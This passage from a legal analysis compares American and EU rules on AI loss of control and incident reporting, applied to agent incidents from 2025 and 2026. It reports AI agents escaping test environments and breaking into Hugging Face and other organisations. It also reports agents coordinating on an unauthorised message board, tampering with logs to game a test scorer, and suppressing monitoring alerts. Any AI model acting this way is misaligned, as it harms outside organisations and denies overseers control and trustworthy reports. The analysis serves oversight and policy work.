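The five-day rule applies to what the Code calls "(self-)exfiltration", whether a thief copies the model's weights or the model copies its own, even if nobody is hurt. The provider must then update its report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

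The list has a gap, however. Suppose a model repeatedly disables its off switch during a test, but stays inside the company's computers and does no damage. The engineers have lost some control, yet none of the four rows clearly applies. This may count as a "near miss", meaning a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A near miss doesn't start any of the deadlines in the table, but it can require the provider to update its report on the model. The provider should do so within a "reasonable" time.

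### A process instead of a threshold

Unlike the American laws, the EU Code has no harm threshold and no list of crimes. The provider of the hospital chain's drug-buying model would still have to consider the case under loss of control, even though the $700 million loss is under $1 billion and the model's conduct may not have been a crime.

However, the Code leaves more to judgement than SB 53, under which everyone can at least agree whether 50 people have died. Each provider following the Code decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, so two careful companies could reach different answers about the same model. The Code tries to limit this freedom by making each company justify its answer to a regulator that can ask for more evidence, which means the definition's effectiveness depends on how well the regulator checks those answers.

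### Criticisms of the definition

Critics of the Act can fairly object that "systemic risk" describes uncertainty about what AI might do, not a measurable quantity. The phrase "significant impact" also does little to help a company predict whether it will break the law. The measurable tiers partly address this, since a provider knows what it is testing for, but it still has to guess whether the AI Office will accept the tiers.

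The Code requires providers to define the tiers by capabilities and lets them add propensities if they choose. This works well for weapons, because if a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, somebody will eventually ask it to. It works less well for loss of control, which often depends on whether a model would resist its operators, not just whether it could. For example, two models might be equally good at hacking, but only one might ever use that skill against its developer.

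For weak models, there is a good argument for focusing on capabilities. They are easier to measure than tendencies and give a cautious upper limit on risk, since a model that can't copy itself won't escape that way whatever its tendencies. Once a model is able to escape, the provider has to justify releasing it based on its tendencies and the safeguards around it. The Code requires providers to assess both, but gives them less guidance on what level is acceptable than it does for capabilities.

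Another criticism concerns liability for harm. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, complained of "legislative gaps" after the EU shelved separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable. The Code does not replace those rules, since it gives victims no claim to compensation.

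The same lawmakers argue that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development. This matters more for loss of control than for most misuse, because a model can escape from a laboratory before any customer uses it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the internal market.

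Each side has some support in the texts. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But Article 55, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk, also covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code extends risk management to development before release. The Commission's position is strongest if the company later sells the model that escaped, because the company then had a duty to assess the risks of developing it. If the company never sells that model, it is much harder to argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

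### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, so it accepted the loss-of-control entry but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

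The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, on how companies must give officials access to models and how the Commission handles cases that may lead to fines.

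The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. It describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data.

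Loss of control soon became the most pressing issue. During the summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss "incidents of loss of control" and whether people can still monitor advanced models. So the Commission already uses the term for incidents much less serious than a lasting escape.

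According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. It also reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

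In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. These people suggested the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would test the exemption directly. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

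It is doubtful whether the AI Office has enough people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and The New Indian Express put the whole office at about 125. Benifei thinks the Act correctly anticipated rogue agents but that the office needs more technical staff and political support. If the law had a fixed list of crimes, an understaffed regulator could at least check an incident against it, but the AI Office has to judge whether a company's scenarios, tests and safety margins were good enough, which takes specialists and a lot of time.

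## What must developers do and report under the American texts before a catastrophe happens?

Many of the American rules on loss of control are outside the catastrophe definitions. SB 1047, for example, did not define a model's escape as a critical harm in itself, but it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to report some escapes within 72 hours. The later laws kept some of these duties and dropped others.

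### The ability to switch a model off

The final text of California's SB 1047 required developers to put in place the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a model. This meant stopping training, the model, and all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. Developers also had to describe in detail when they would do this and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that the model was helping to run.

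The duty covered only what the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, and it arguably did not cover a copy that had escaped to a foreign server. The bill partly filled this gap by requiring companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which certain customers trained or ran models. This applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and an escaped copy on a few rented servers would have used far less.

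The original RAISE Act had no shutdown duty. Legislators dropped the shutdown disclosure in SB 53's July 2025 draft, so a developer can comply with SB 53 without a working off switch, unless its own framework promises one. By early October 2026, Newsom had signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

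### Models used inside the company

A model can escape before any customer has used it, because developers first test new models and often use them on their own software.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act applied their release bans to much of this internal use. The original RAISE Act defined "deploy" to include using a model, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. A company that let an unreleased model run its payroll would therefore have deployed it, which the bill prohibited if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar rule, with an exception for training and "reasonable evaluation".

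Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the payroll model. But the developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

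This last phrase is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to look for misalignment. Suppose a developer has one model check the code another model writes, and the checker approves changes it should have flagged. Engineers could still switch off both models, but the checker has helped the other model get around oversight. But the developer must consider such cases only as a source of catastrophic risk, so it can leave them out if it concludes that they could never lead to harm on that scale.

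The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". It is doubtful whether a model that copies out its own weights is a "party", since lawyers normally use the word for people and organizations. The EU Code avoids this doubt by treating the model itself as a possible insider threat.

The July draft of SB 53 required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. By September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had replaced this requirement with one for confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the assessments.

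The amended RAISE Act also requires these summaries but is slightly stricter than SB 53. A developer can set its own reasonable schedule in California, but New York's office must agree to any departure from quarterly summaries. The New York State Senate's text also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A vague paragraph on oversight might be enough in California but probably not in New York.

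### Incidents under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had nearly identical lists of reportable incidents:

- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- the theft, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model (in SB 1047, only to cause or materially enable a critical harm).

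The first item is narrower than it sounds, because an incident counted under SB 1047 only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". If a user asked an agent only for a list of restaurants and the agent booked one, it would have acted without a request, but the developer would not have had to report it.

New York's wording differed slightly from SB 1047's: in AGORA's copy of the original RAISE Act, an incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". The difference could matter for behaviour during laboratory tests, which neither text excluded. Suppose a model disables its off switch during a test on a sealed computer. The test hasn't made anybody less safe, and the engineers now know more, so a developer could argue that SB 1047 required no report. But the result is evidence that the model is more dangerous than the engineers had thought, so New York's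 version would probably have applied.

### SB 53's four critical safety incidents

SB 53 has a different list, which legislators narrowed considerably between July and September 2025. The amended RAISE Act copies the final version.

| Incident | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a model's weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
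| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Reportable | Reportable, but with a different definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or "damage to rights in money or property" | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Reportable, except in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Same exception, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

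The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrowing of some incidents "to those that actually result in harm" among the changes legislators made to address opposition concerns. The evidence that this change was a concession is therefore stronger than the evidence that the changes to the autonomous-conduct clause were concessions.

If spies steal the weights of a company's best model, or the model copies out its own weights, the company doesn't have to report this as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. By then, the copy may have been running for months, and the company may never find out that the copy was involved in the harm.

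The July wording was too broad because it covered every unauthorized access, even an employee briefly opening the wrong folder. Legislators could have excluded such cases by requiring that the weights leave the company's computers, much as the EU Code does. They required an injury instead, which also excludes the most serious thefts and escapes before anyone is injured, when a warning would be most useful.

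In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the whistleblower section has a second list of critical safety incidents, which still includes the theft or alteration of model weights that leads to property damage. But that list only helps determine which employees the law protects, and it doesn't require developers to report incidents.

The **materialized catastrophic risk** item requires harm that meets the full catastrophe definition, so a report under it can help the state respond to a disaster but comes too late to warn of one.

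**Loss of control.** A single injury is enough, even a minor one. The phrase "loss of control" is undefined, but it is probably broader than evasion, because courts usually assume that different words in a statute have different meanings. It should therefore cover a software fault that makes an agent running a hospital's drug pumps ignore every command and injure a patient. A developer could reply that legislators used both terms for the same danger.

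Removing property damage created a large gap. Suppose an escaped agent empties bank accounts of $900 million. Under the July draft, the developer would have had to report this as a loss of control. Under the enacted law, neither this item nor the previous one applies, because nobody has been injured and the loss is below $1 billion. Most agents work through software and can reach a bank account more easily than a person's body, so loss of control probably causes financial harm more often than injury.

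**Deception** is the only item that doesn't require harm, which makes it the law's main early warning of misalignment. But the model must deceive its developer, so tricking a bank that uses the model is not enough. It must also use deception to subvert controls or monitoring, so a model that openly switches off its monitoring software might not qualify.

California's law excludes an evaluation only from the deception item, and only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding safety evaluations, which is too broad. Suppose engineers are testing how well a model writes code, and it falsifies its activity log to hide a forbidden shortcut. The exclusion should not apply, because they did not design the test to elicit deception. It would apply if they had deliberately tempted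 the model to falsify the log. Excluding such experiments is reasonable, because researchers might run fewer of them if they had to report every successful one.

The condition that legislators added after July is the harder one. A falsified log is reportable only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the law doesn't specify what the developer should compare the risk with. It makes more sense to compare it with what the developer has already told the state than with the developer's own previous estimate, since the report is meant to give officials new information. If the developer's own estimate were the baseline, a company that already expected its model to lie could argue that another lie changes nothing, and the companies with the most deceptive models would have the least to report. Even when compared with what the state has been told, a single falsified log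 may not demonstrate much about the risk of 50 deaths, while hundreds over several weeks might.

### Deadlines and penalties

| Text | Who receives the report | Ordinary deadline | Imminent danger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney General | 72 hours | No separate deadline | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations |
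| RAISE Act as passed (since replaced) | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | 72 hours | No separate deadline | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
| Amended RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A developer in New York therefore can't delay its report until it has finished investigating.

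The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then inform a suitable authority, such as the police. Suppose a model escapes without deceiving anyone and is about to shut down a hospital's power supply. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the event fits none of the four items that define a critical safety incident, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn anyone. After the first injury, the developer must give a warning within 24 hours if more people are in danger.

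Legislators could fix this by applying the 24-hour rule to any loss of control that poses an imminent danger. Most companies would probably call the police anyway, but a legal duty would help an employee whose managers wanted to wait.

SB 1047 set its penalties as a share of training costs, so a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing power could have led to a $10 million penalty. The penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or was an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that hid a model's harmless escape might have faced only a court order.

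SB 53 has no such condition, but legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million between July and September. Even for the smallest "large" developer, that is only about 0.2% of yearly revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that ignores its framework for a month commits one violation or thirty. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act penalize only large developers for failing to report.

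Employees may tell the state about some dangers that developers don't have to report. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a reasonable belief that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer could therefore tell the Attorney General about a model's escape that had not yet hurt anyone. The final version of SB 53 no longer protects contractors, and the amended RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections.

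New York's office has another way to close the gaps, because the amended Act lets it adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could try to use this power to require reports of escapes that cause no injury. Developers might object that this goes beyond the list legislators chose, but the Act allows new requirements that support safety and transparency. SB 53 doesn't give California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power.

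### Loss of control in companies' frameworks

SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds and doesn't require a separate one for loss of control, so companies can treat it very differently from one another.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers "AI sabotage and loss of control" alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and uses tiers to evaluate a model's capabilities in these areas.

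xAI had a numerical threshold before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that the company's Risk Management Framework set a limit for loss of control of less than 1 dishonest answer in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. For biological and chemical risks, the limit was less than 1 answer in 20 to restricted questions.

xAI's threshold has the advantage that outsiders can understand it and repeat the test. But a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass, and the test measures only one part of the danger. An honest model might still copy itself to another server and admit it when asked. A dishonest model might have no means of escaping. The threshold is therefore precise about something that is only loosely related to loss of control. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

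METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework among twelve companies' published policies. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the Act, but that framework is not necessarily the policy METR lists, and a developer's other policies may remain voluntary. Anthropic, for example, has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework.

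A company can also weaken its framework without the state's approval. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. A company can therefore drop its promises about loss of control when it wants to, though it must disclose material changes to any that are in its SB 53 framework.

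### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

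OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model.

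The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international tests of independent work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has a reasonable safety argument behind it. A model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out a plan against its developer, even if it is good at hacking. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It also handled uncertainty differently for the two risks. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated the model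 as High. For autonomy, it took the lack of a positive result as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

The timing of the clarification also weakens OpenAI's defence. OpenAI may have complied if the safety report only clarified the existing SB 53 framework, but if the report changed a requirement, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and justify the change. The exemption for good-faith statements would not settle the matter, because it applies to false or misleading statements, not to a failure to follow the framework.

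The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project returned to the issue in July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes the group's founder as arguing that these models clearly had long-range autonomy. His argument is a good reason to ask which safeguards OpenAI used in July, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, because the July models were different and probably more capable.

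That July article calls the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, while the February one says the Midas Project's claim concerns legally binding promises. Both descriptions can be partly right, because OpenAI chose what to promise but must keep the promises in its SB 53 framework.

### Enforcement and official reports so far

No company is publicly known to have been penalized under SB 53. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models.

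Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards.

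Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53. Older laws have some advantages for the state, because they don't require an incident to fit one of SB 53's four items and a court order may change more than a $1 million penalty would. But they don't specify in advance which tests a developer must run or which incidents it must report. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" business practices in general, so the state could in principle use it to bring a claim over a breach of SB 53.

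California has not published any official report of a critical safety incident. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that reviewed SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

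Developers may have filed reports even though none have been published. Cal OES, California's emergency office, invites developers on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially, and SB 53 exempts both from public-records requests. The office must publish its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, but only with anonymized and combined information. New York's first summary is due a year later.

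## Would the AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 have counted?

None of the AI agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026 appears to meet the American definitions of catastrophe. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and the reported damage is far below even SB 1047's threshold of $500 million. But in several incidents a model behaved much as the autonomous-conduct and evasion clauses describe, so they show how those clauses might apply to a similar incident that did more harm. They also tested SB 53's reporting rules, and California's emergency office concluded that the law did not require a report of the best-known incident.

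### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company believed a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers got into a few of the targets and took data.

People chose the targets and set the task. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that the hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it. The hackers also lied to the model about the purpose of the work, and in Anthropic's account they, not the model, deceived the company.

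This case falls between a hacker who directs every step and one who only names a target. The hacker gave only a few approvals, but each time he knew what he was approving and could have called off the attack. His involvement was therefore probably "meaningful", which would put the attack outside SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause. A lawyer could still argue that a criminal's approval isn't the kind of oversight the legislature meant. The state would have had an easier case under SB 1047's test of "limited" oversight.

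The evasion clause probably doesn't apply either, because the model did what its users asked and it was the users who got past Anthropic's safeguards.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI says in its technical report that it disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the test in a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. It had asked the models to hack but, as KQED points out, not to break into another company.

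The agents got out of the closed environment and inferred that Hugging Face might have the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on its production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

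OpenAI's monitoring tools did raise alarms. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

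Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings adds that about 1,200 agents used the board, and that agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test, partly by trying to tamper with logs. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

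OpenAI confined the investigation to a period of 18 days, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their report is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of how well OpenAI supervised them.

### The Anthropic tests and the Australian portal

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, that the break-ins went back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the models broke out of their test environments.

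The difference between these two accounts matters for the evasion clause. A model that defeats a barrier engineers built to contain it arguably evades their control, but if the engineers left the test connected to the internet by mistake, the model may only have used the access it had. The autonomous-conduct clause covers an unattended cyberattack whether or not the model had to escape first.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. California's lawsuit against the company alleges that its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites that month, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. How the clauses apply also depends on the agent's task, who was watching it and whether it got round a restriction, so the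 table marks several answers as unknown.

### How each text would classify the four cases

"Clear" means the wording and the reported facts settle the question, and "arguable" means both sides have a reasonable case. The rows on the autonomous-conduct and evasion clauses leave out the harm threshold because every answer would be no if it were included. SB 53 was not yet in force during the espionage campaign, and neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act applied to any of these events.

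| Question | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm reach an American threshold? | Probably not; value of the stolen data unknown | Clear: no | Clear: no | No sign of it |
| Does SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause fit? | Arguable, probably not | Clear: yes | Arguable, probably yes | Unknown |
| Does SB 53's evasion clause fit? | Arguable, probably not | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable; depends on whether the models defeated a barrier | Unknown |
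| Does SB 53 require an incident report? | Clear: no | Arguable, only as deception | Probably not; any deception unknown | Probably not; any deception unknown |
| Would SB 1047 have required a report? | Arguable, probably not | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable, probably yes | Unknown |
| Would the original RAISE Act have required a report? | Arguable, probably yes | Clear: yes | Arguable, probably yes | Unknown |
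| Which risks in the EU Code fit? | Clear: cyber offence | Clear: cyber offence and loss of control | Clear: cyber offence; arguable: loss of control | Arguable: both |
| Does the EU Code call for an incident report? | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable, probably yes | Unknown |

The espionage campaign would be classified differently under California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act because the two texts set different tests for unauthorised use. Under the RAISE Act, any unauthorised use could be a reportable incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 1047, the use had to cause or materially enable a critical harm, which these thefts probably did not.

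The same two texts would have treated the Hugging Face incident more alike. The agents acted "other than at the request of a user", and the controls meant to isolate them failed badly. But the agents reached the internet from their developer's computers without copying out the model's weights, so the item on the "escape" of weights would not have applied.

### An agent that does what its task rewards

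According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said publicly that its models had acted without malicious intent, only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, also thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AI researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means that a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted.

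This explanation is important for engineers, who need to know what to fix, but it is a weak legal defence because criminal law usually depends much more on what a person meant to do than on why. A student who breaks into a professor's office to steal the exam answers intends to break in and steal, even though he has no wish to harm the professor.

The issue is even simpler under SB 53, because a cyberattack counts whether or not it would be a crime if a human did it. Breaking into a company's servers with other people's credentials would probably meet any definition of "cyberattack".

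SB 1047 did rely on a comparison with human crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that had done the same thing would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Only California's Penal Code mattered under SB 1047, and it doesn't include that Act, but it has its own offence of knowingly accessing a computer system without permission.

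A developer's best argument is that the model did not act "knowingly", because a model that engineers have told to hack a simulated network might treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. This argument is fairly weak for the Hugging Face agents, because they went there believing that an outside company might hold the answers. It could be stronger for Anthropic's misconfigured tests if the models had good reason to think a real organisation was one of their practice targets.

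Evasion raises a similar question, because the agents apparently aimed for a better score rather than freedom from their developers. SB 53 does not require a model to seek that freedom, so deliberately defeating a control for another purpose should count as evasion.

OpenAI could answer that it never lost the power to stop the agents. On 20 July it ended the test soon after investigating the latest alert, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. It could add that on 27 June its staff knew of some of the agents' unauthorised activity and let the test continue, so the model could hardly have evaded a decision to stop the test.

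That argument is good for June but weaker for the events after 5 July. By then OpenAI had closed the channel through which the agents communicated, but on 8 July agents built another in a different part of the same service. They then attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge. If control means the power to direct, correct or stop a model, OpenAI's attempt at correction failed, and it couldn't use its power to stop an attack it didn't know about. The better reading is therefore that the agents evaded OpenAI's control, at least for several days.

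The harm would also have to come from a single incident. About 700 agents took part, but they worked together against one company over two and a half days, so a court would probably treat the attack as one incident. Break-ins at several unconnected organisations, months apart, would be much harder to treat that way.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Of the items on SB 53's list, only deception of the developer might have made the Hugging Face attack reportable. That item does not require an injury, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

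SB 53's reporting rules exclude an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deception, though Mission Local and KQED describe the rules as excluding evaluations in general. ExploitGym measures how well models hack, so it doesn't obviously qualify for the exclusion.

The test invited the models to defeat the security controls on their practice targets, which did not include OpenAI's own logs or scoring program. It would therefore be a weak reply for OpenAI to say that deception is part of hacking and that a test which rewards a model for getting past security controls invites this behaviour.

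For comparison, in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to get out of an isolated system and send a message back. It did so, then also reached the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do. If it had deceived its monitors to send the message, the case for applying the exclusion would have been much stronger. It is less clear that the exclusion would cover deception used to reach the wider internet.

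Another obstacle to calling the log tampering reportable is that the scorer only marks a test, so it may not be one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". This objection isn't very persuasive, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and engineers rely on logs to monitor what their agents do.

The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to apply. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test does not show that agents are more likely to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The state could answer that these agents cheated by attacking a real company, and that agents that try to falsify logs could hide a worse attack. On balance, OpenAI should have reported the attempts to tamper with logs, but the wording is too uncertain to say that failing to report them would have broken the law.

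A later discovery may fit this item better. According to the complaint quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

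### A serious intrusion without an injury

In 2025 a press release from Senator Wiener's office gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report under SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face looks like both. But the enacted law requires companies to report such incidents only if there is an injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophe or a deceived developer.

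The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the attack, because it also required reports of a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Hugging Face lost the secrecy of private code and had to replace stolen credentials, but the final list does not include harms of this kind.

Stolen information fits badly even into the catastrophe definition. SB 53 covers damage to or loss of intangible property, but a company whose files have been copied still has the files. If a spy copied designs worth $2 billion, the AI developer could argue that the owner had lost only the secrecy of the designs. The definition also doesn't count loss of privacy. If an agent copied the medical records of a million Australians, the breach would not count towards the threshold unless it led to deaths, serious injuries or a loss of property.

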